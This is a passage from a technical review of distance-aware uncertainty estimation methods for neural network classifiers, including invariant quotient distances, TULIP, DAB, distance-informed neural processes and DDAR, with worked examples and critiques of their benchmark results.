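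Combining the two ideas seems straightforward in theory. A fixed invariant map could feed into a residual network with spectral normalisation and a Gaussian process output layer. The residual network would then preserve distances between orbits, so its lower bound would no longer conflict with invariance. If the invariant map has lower and upper constants of 1 and √2, and the network has one residual block with a limit of 0.9, the combination has constants of 0.1 and about 2.7 in the quotient distance. Adding more blocks weakens the guarantee as before, and training could still shrink differences that matter for detection but not for the labels.

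### Changes that do not form a suitable group

Some changes in lighting fit the theory. Adding the same amount to every pixel preserves distances, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. Subtracting the image's average then gives features with a distortion of 1. In the earlier example of a fixed camera, brightening a photograph changed it slightly more than a new object did. Subtracting the average removes the effect of the brightening, while the object still adds about 18 to the squared distance.

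Contrast does not fit, because halving the contrast of two images also halves the distance between them. Any image becomes almost black when dimmed enough, so if all dimmed copies counted as equivalent, every orbit would come arbitrarily close to the black image and all the quotient distances would be zero. Cahill and colleagues give a similar example in the plane, where treating points as equivalent under stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other by the same factor makes every distance zero. A designer can instead rescale each image to a standard contrast, but this also magnifies the noise in dark photographs.

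Quotient distances also have difficulty when only small changes are harmless. Rotating a digit by 30 degrees may leave its meaning unchanged, but a group that contains this rotation also contains the 180-degree rotation made by repeating it six times. The quotient distance between a 6 and a 9 can therefore be close to zero. Training on slightly rotated copies does not have this problem.

Changes of background or artistic style fit the theory even less well. Replacing a beach behind a dog with a forest discards the beach, so the change can't be undone from the new image alone. The same set of replacements can also reduce the distance between very different photographs or increase it between similar ones. Rewordings of a sentence don't form an obvious group either, because which ones keep the meaning depends on the sentence. Bisimulation metrics can assign distance zero to equivalent inputs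 without any group, but computing them requires knowing the consequences of actions.

### Choosing the group

Even with a suitable group, the designer has to decide whether its changes matter, because neither the theory nor the training data determines this. If x2 in the earlier two-input classifier is the temperature of a distant planet, the designer can treat inputs that differ only in x2 as equivalent. The quotient distance is then |x1 − y1|, so (1, 1000) is at distance zero from (1, 0) and is not flagged. If x2 is a patient's test result, the designer should leave shifts of x2 out of the group, and the distance stays at 1,000.

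Adding changes to a group can only reduce the quotient distance, since the minimum covers more versions, so too large a group hides new inputs. False alarms occur when the group is too small. Derksen notes that one may want to leave reflections out when comparing specimens. Whether to include them also matters for drugs, because mirror-image molecules can affect the body differently. If the group includes reflections, an untested mirror image of a familiar drug is at distance zero from it.

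A designer who is unsure whether a transformation matters can keep the information about it in a separate part of the representation. *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* (2025) studies maps with two parts: φ([x]), which is the same for every version of an input, and ψ(x), which distinguishes the versions. It gives conditions under which the pair is bi-Lipschitz. For a drug molecule, φ could describe its structure regardless of reflection, and ψ could record which of the two mirror-image forms it is.

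## Separating the features for prediction from the features for uncertainty

A two-part map like the one for drug molecules requires a known group of changes. Without one, a network can still separate prediction from uncertainty estimation by predicting the label from its last layer and computing the uncertainty from something else, such as earlier layers or a stored summary of the training data.

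### When preserved distances help a classifier

Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024), in *Transitional Uncertainty with Layered Intermediate Predictions*, argue that preserving distances in a network's output features helps when those distances carry information about the label, and hinders learning otherwise. To restate the information bottleneck in terms of distances, they divide the input space into sets in which every point lies at a different distance from a fixed anchor, so the distance identifies the point. Compressing the input then means minimising the mutual information between feature distances and input distances, whereas a distance constraint is meant to keep the two alike.

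The derivation is weak because it assumes that the network already preserves input distances. The feature distances then determine the input distances exactly, so every such network has the same mutual information and there is nothing left to minimise. The claim therefore rests mainly on experiments.

Benkert and colleagues trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100 with and without spectral normalisation. Normalisation raised accuracy from 75.9% to 77.4% on the full dataset, and it also helped when they removed photographs at random. They then unbalanced the classes by removing 80% of the training photographs from some classes and 90% of the test photographs from the same number of other classes. When this affects all 100 classes, the 50 with full training sets supply 83% of the training photographs but only 9% of the test photographs. Spectral normalisation significantly lowered accuracy when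 the imbalance was severe.

They also compared complete methods on the fully imbalanced data. With 50 layers, an ordinary network was 50.6% accurate and SNGP was 45.8% accurate. SNGP's AUROC for detecting SVHN images was slightly higher, 0.783 compared with 0.747, but the difference was within the variation between training runs.

Benkert and colleagues' experiment tests their claim only indirectly. They treat the many photographs of rarely tested classes as irrelevant information, but imbalance only changes how often each class occurs, and the same visual differences still distinguish the classes. Charpentier and colleagues' coloured digits are a more direct test because colour was unrelated to the label, and constrained networks did lose accuracy in that experiment.

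### Reading uncertainty from several layers

Benkert and colleagues' own method, TULIP, leaves the features unconstrained and collects information before later layers discard it. It attaches small classifiers, called exits, to several intermediate layers and gives each one a Gaussian process output layer like SNGP's. For K classes with scores g_1 to g_K, an exit's uncertainty is

K / (K + Σ exp(g_k)).

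With ten classes, the uncertainty is 0.06 when one score is 5 and the other nine are 0, and 0.95 when all ten are −3. TULIP takes a weighted average of the uncertainties from the exits, and the network's last layer still makes the prediction. The exits increase memory use by about half, whereas an ensemble of five networks uses five times as much memory as a single network.

To choose the weights, Benkert and colleagues hold back a tenth of the training images and ignore their labels. They count how often the predicted class changes from one exit to the next, then fit weights that separate images with many changes from images with few. This procedure requires no unfamiliar images. On CIFAR-10, the fitted weights gave an AUROC of 0.946 against SVHN, compared with 0.840 for equal weights. Using only early exits gave poor uncertainty estimates, which Benkert and colleagues attribute to the irrelevant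 information in early layers.

A toy dataset of three spiral arms shows why using several layers can work better than using several networks. Ten separately trained networks disagreed only near the boundaries between classes, because they can all discard the same information. The exits at different layers of a single network disagreed more as inputs moved away from the data.

### A guarantee for one pair of inputs at a time

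Benkert and colleagues support TULIP with a proposition about distances. Let d_l(x, y) be the distance between the features of inputs x and y at layer l. If the first layer never gives two different inputs the same features, the proposition states that there are weights r_l and a constant C such that

Σ r_l d_l(x, y) = C d(x, y),

and that suitable weights make C equal to 1.

The proof multiplies the factors by which successive layers stretch or shrink the distance between x and y. These factors, and therefore C, differ from pair to pair. For a single pair, the proposition is almost trivial, since any positive number is a multiple of any other. Suppose we have two pairs of images, and the images in each pair are 10 apart. The first layer places one pair 5 apart and the other 0.01 apart, and later layers collapse both. Making C equal to 1 takes a first-layer weight of 2 for one pair and 1,000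 for the other. TULIP uses the same weights for every input, so the proposition does not show that TULIP preserves distances.

A stronger assumption is that the first layer satisfies the lower bound with the same L1 > 0 for every pair. If its weight r_0 is also positive and no other weight is negative, the sum is guaranteed to be at least r_0 · L1 · d(x, y) for every pair. Smith and colleagues' theorem does not rule out such a first layer, because a first layer can have more outputs than inputs. Benkert and colleagues suggest applying spectral normalisation to the first layer, although this alone limits only stretching. They left it out of TULIP because the uncertainty estimates were no worse without it.

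TULIP's uncertainty depends on the exits' class scores, not on distances between features, so even the stronger guarantee would not cover it. A 50-layer residual network has 16 blocks, so with ten classes, an exit after every block would produce 160 scores in total. A CIFAR photograph has 3,072 values, so some very different images must get nearly the same scores.

### How TULIP responds to corruption and new classes

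Benkert and colleagues tested TULIP on corrupted versions of both CIFAR datasets. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs differ from its training photographs only in appearance, while corrupted CIFAR-100 photographs also show new classes. The roles are reversed for a network trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of 50-layer networks on uncorrupted photographs and their AUROC for detecting each kind of corrupted photograph.

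| Training set and method | Accuracy | Corrupted, familiar classes | Corrupted, new classes | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 95.5% | 0.715 | 0.903 | 0.927 |
| CIFAR-10, SNGP | 95.0% | 0.721 | 0.928 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10, TULIP | 94.9% | 0.738 | 0.936 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 77.6% | 0.680 | 0.832 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-100, SNGP | 75.1% | 0.707 | 0.821 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100, TULIP | 78.4% | 0.738 | 0.868 | 0.955 |

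Benkert and colleagues count a high AUROC as a success in every column, although for corrupted familiar classes it can reflect false alarms. All three methods responded more strongly when the corrupted images also showed new classes, so they detected some new content. But part of TULIP's advantage comes from its response to corruption. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 0.058 higher than softmax's for corrupted familiar classes and only 0.036 higher for corrupted new ones.

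A test on CT scans is more informative about surface change because it measures how well the uncertainty identifies mistakes. Three datasets show the same 11 organs, each in a different plane. Benkert and colleagues trained a network on one plane, added scans from another plane to the test set, and measured how well the uncertainty separated wrong predictions from correct ones. Averaged over the six combinations of training plane and added plane, AUROC was 0.85 for TULIP, 0.83 for softmax and 0.81 for SNGP. TULIP's uncertainty is therefore slightly more useful when appearance changes and the labels stay the same.

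The gap between TULIP and SNGP grew with network depth. With 152 layers, SNGP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 90.5% and its AUROC for detecting SVHN images to 0.847, while TULIP reached 94.2% and 0.945. Benkert and colleagues attribute this to SNGP's distance guarantee weakening with depth. That could explain the poorer detection, but not the lower accuracy, since the softmax network had no such guarantee and was 95.9% accurate.

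TULIP can also extend a network that someone else has trained. Benkert and colleagues attached exits to a trained 101-layer ImageNet network. This left its predictions unchanged and raised AUROC for detecting corrupted photographs from 0.867 to 0.885.

### Choosing a layer that has not collapsed

*Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* looks for a single suitable layer in a finished network. For each layer, it computes two numbers from familiar images:

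- The spread of the features within classes, as a share of their total spread. The method treats a layer as collapsed if this share is below 0.2. For two equally common classes with centres 2 apart on a line, that happens when the standard deviation within each class is below 0.5.
- The accuracy of a simple classifier that assigns each image to the nearest class centre.

The method selects the most accurate layer that has not collapsed and compresses its features. It then fits a Gaussian to each class, as DDU does, and trains a new linear classifier on the same features. The prediction and the uncertainty therefore still share features, but these come from an earlier layer. The original last layer could still make the predictions instead.

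The largest gain was on VGG-16, a network without residual connections, for which spectral normalisation gives no lower bound. When the network was trained on handwritten digits, the new method raised its AUROC for detecting FashionMNIST images from 0.93 to 1.0. An 18-layer residual network already scored 0.99, and neither the new method nor spectral normalisation improved on that.

On CIFAR-10, the method lowered a wide residual network's accuracy from 96.0% to 95.8% but reduced the typical gap between confidence and accuracy from 2.3 percentage points to 0.5. Retraining with spectral normalisation left the gap at 2.2. However, the method changes the output layer as well as the features, so it is unclear which change improved the confidence estimates.

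A layer can do well on both numbers and still be insensitive to some unfamiliar inputs. In the earlier example with two variables, where the label is the sign of x1, suppose one layer keeps both variables and the next keeps only x1. The within-class share is 0.68 in the first layer and 0.36 in the second, so neither counts as collapsed, and the nearest-centre classifier is equally accurate on both. The method therefore gives no basis for choosing the first layer, although only that layer can be used to detect an x2 of 1000. Variation within classes shows that the features retain some information besides the label, but it doesn't show which information they retain.

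The paper tests a version of this example by changing x2 for one training input and checking where in the network the change disappears. With a tight limit on stretching, the last feature layer still distinguished the altered input from the original. With a looser limit, the last layer merged them but an earlier one kept them apart. Information useful for detection can therefore survive in the middle of a network, even if the selection rule does not always find it. The paper's detection tests use images from other datasets as the unfamiliar inputs and do not include corrupted images of familiar classes.

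### Distance to a compressed training set

*A Rate-Distortion View of Uncertainty Quantification* (Apostolopoulou, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Distance Aware Bottleneck (DAB), which compresses the features further and measures distance differently. DAB maps each input to a Gaussian distribution instead of a point. It summarises the whole training set with a codebook, a small collection of Gaussians that the network learns. For CIFAR-10, the codebook has ten entries and each Gaussian has eight dimensions.

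The uncertainty of an input x is its average distance from the codebook:

u(x) = Σ_κ π_x(κ) · KL(p_x ‖ q_κ).

Here p_x is the input's Gaussian, q_κ is entry κ of the codebook, and the weights π_x(κ) add to one and are larger for closer entries. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. In one dimension, with mean m and standard deviation s for the input, and m′ and s′ for the entry, it equals

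ln(s′/s) + (s² + (m − m′)²) / 2s′² − 1/2.

Unlike Euclidean distance between means, this distance takes spread into account. Suppose an input's Gaussian has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The divergence is 1.2 for an entry with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, but 4.5 for an entry with mean 6 and standard deviation 1, although both means are 3 away. An input can also be far from an entry with the same mean, since the divergence is 2.9 if the input's standard deviation is 3 and the entry's is 1.

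Training alternates between improving the network and updating the codebook. The loss is lower when the network predicts the labels correctly and when the inputs' Gaussians are close to the codebook entries. The table compares DAB with two other methods after training on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the AUROC for identifying the classifier's mistakes on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Own mistakes |
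| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNGP | 0.971 | 0.908 | 0.897 |
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.970 | 0.916 | 0.951 |
| DAB | 0.986 | 0.922 | 0.930 |

DAB describes each photograph with only 44 numbers, eight for the mean and 36 for the spread, so it cannot preserve distances between images in general. Its results are further evidence that good detection on these benchmarks does not require preserving those distances. However, compressing further, to two dimensions instead of eight, lowered AUROC to 0.748 for SVHN and 0.678 for CIFAR-100.

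The uncertainty measure contributed to these results. On the same DAB networks, replacing the distance from the codebook with the evenness of the class probabilities lowered AUROC to 0.964 for SVHN and 0.891 for CIFAR-100. Apostolopoulou and colleagues also conclude that statistical distances are more informative than Euclidean ones, but they base this on comparisons with other complete methods, which differ from DAB in more than the distance they use.

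DAB's distance responds to anything that moves an input's Gaussian away from those of the training images, including some surface changes. Apostolopoulou and colleagues measured how well DAB separates corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs from ordinary ones of the same classes. AUROC stayed roughly between 0.5 and 0.6 for changes in brightness but was around 0.9 for blur resembling frosted glass. DAB therefore separated photographs with this blur from ordinary ones about as well as it separated the new classes in CIFAR-100. In this test, they did not check whether the uncertainty was higher for the corrupted photographs that the classifier got wrong.

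### A second path, and learned prototypes

*Distance-informed Neural Processes* (Venkataramanan and Denzler, 2025) describes a model that predicts labels for new inputs from a set of labelled examples. The model's global path summarises all the examples together, and its local path compares the new input with each example, using features meant to preserve distance. A penalty keeps the smallest and largest singular values of the local path's weight matrices between 0.1 and 1.

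This penalty does not prevent collapse when a layer reduces the number of dimensions. For example, a layer that keeps x1 and drops x2 has a single singular value of 1, so it incurs no penalty. For images, both paths also start from the same 512 features of a VGG-16 network, and the local path can't recover information missing from those features.

The local path also responds to distance less reliably than Venkataramanan and Denzler suggest. The formula divides the weights on the examples by their total, so they always add to one. This conflicts with their statement that, far from the examples, all the weights tend to zero and the model returns to its prior. In the formula's units, examples at distances 100 and 101 get weights of 0.73 and 0.27, the same as examples at distances 0 and 1. The model can still learn to be uncertain far from the examples because its final layers also receive the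 local features directly, but the formula does not guarantee it.

Adding the penalty reduced the gap between confidence and accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 4.2 percentage points to 1.1, with almost no change in accuracy. It also raised a score for detecting CIFAR-100 images as unfamiliar from 87.9 to 90.6 out of 100. The main image tests take their unfamiliar images from other datasets, so they do not separate new content from surface change.

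*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) introduces DDAR, which drops the Lipschitz constraint. DDAR learns a set of reference vectors, called prototypes, and describes each input by its cosine similarity to each of them. A DUQ output layer then measures distance between these descriptions. Two extra loss terms keep the prototypes different from each other and discourage the network from relying on just one.

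Zhang and colleagues call the result distance preserving, but their proposition states only an upper bound, which does not rule out collapse. A lower bound would, but it cannot hold here because cosine similarity ignores length. The feature vectors (1, 0) and (100, 0) have the same similarity to every prototype, so no later layer can distinguish them. DDAR's uncertainty can therefore respond only to changes in feature direction. This could matter for detection, since CSI found that feature vector length helps identify unfamiliar images. DDAR's main image test, CIFAR against SVHN, changes content and appearance together.

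### Deciding later which changes matter

Keeping more information is not enough for a system to distinguish changes that matter from changes that don't. In the warehouse example, if the features record colour, the distance increases both for a red drum full of acid and for a harmless blue drum in red light.

As long as the features still record both changes, a later layer or a person can determine which one matters. A small extra layer may learn the difference from a few labelled photographs. Before anyone has labelled a red drum, the system can at least flag the first one for a person to label.

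DAB's ImageNet experiments give some support to this reply. Apostolopoulou and colleagues froze the features of a pretrained 50-layer network and trained DAB on top of them. To identify the classifier's mistakes, they added a loss term that pushed misclassified training photographs away from the codebook. They left this term out to detect photographs of other classes. AUROC was 0.866 for mistakes and 0.732 for other classes, compared with 0.868 and 0.743 when they also retrained the underlying network. The same frozen features could therefore be used for both tasks, but the designer had to choose which task to train DAB for.

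Leaving the decision to a person can require many questions. Suppose one drum in 1,000 is red, one in 20 stands under a reddish lamp, and the system asks a person about every drum in either group. It will ask about 51 questions per 1,000 drums to find the one red drum. If an extra layer learns from the answers to ignore that lamp, the number falls to about one, but it would rise again if someone installed a different lamp.

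The extra layer needs the features themselves for this, because the uncertainty score may be the same for red light and red paint. The lamp also tints the floor, while the paint colours only the drum, so the layer can distinguish them if the features record the drum and the floor separately. It can't if the method passes on only a single distance. A person who receives the question also needs to see the photograph with the score.
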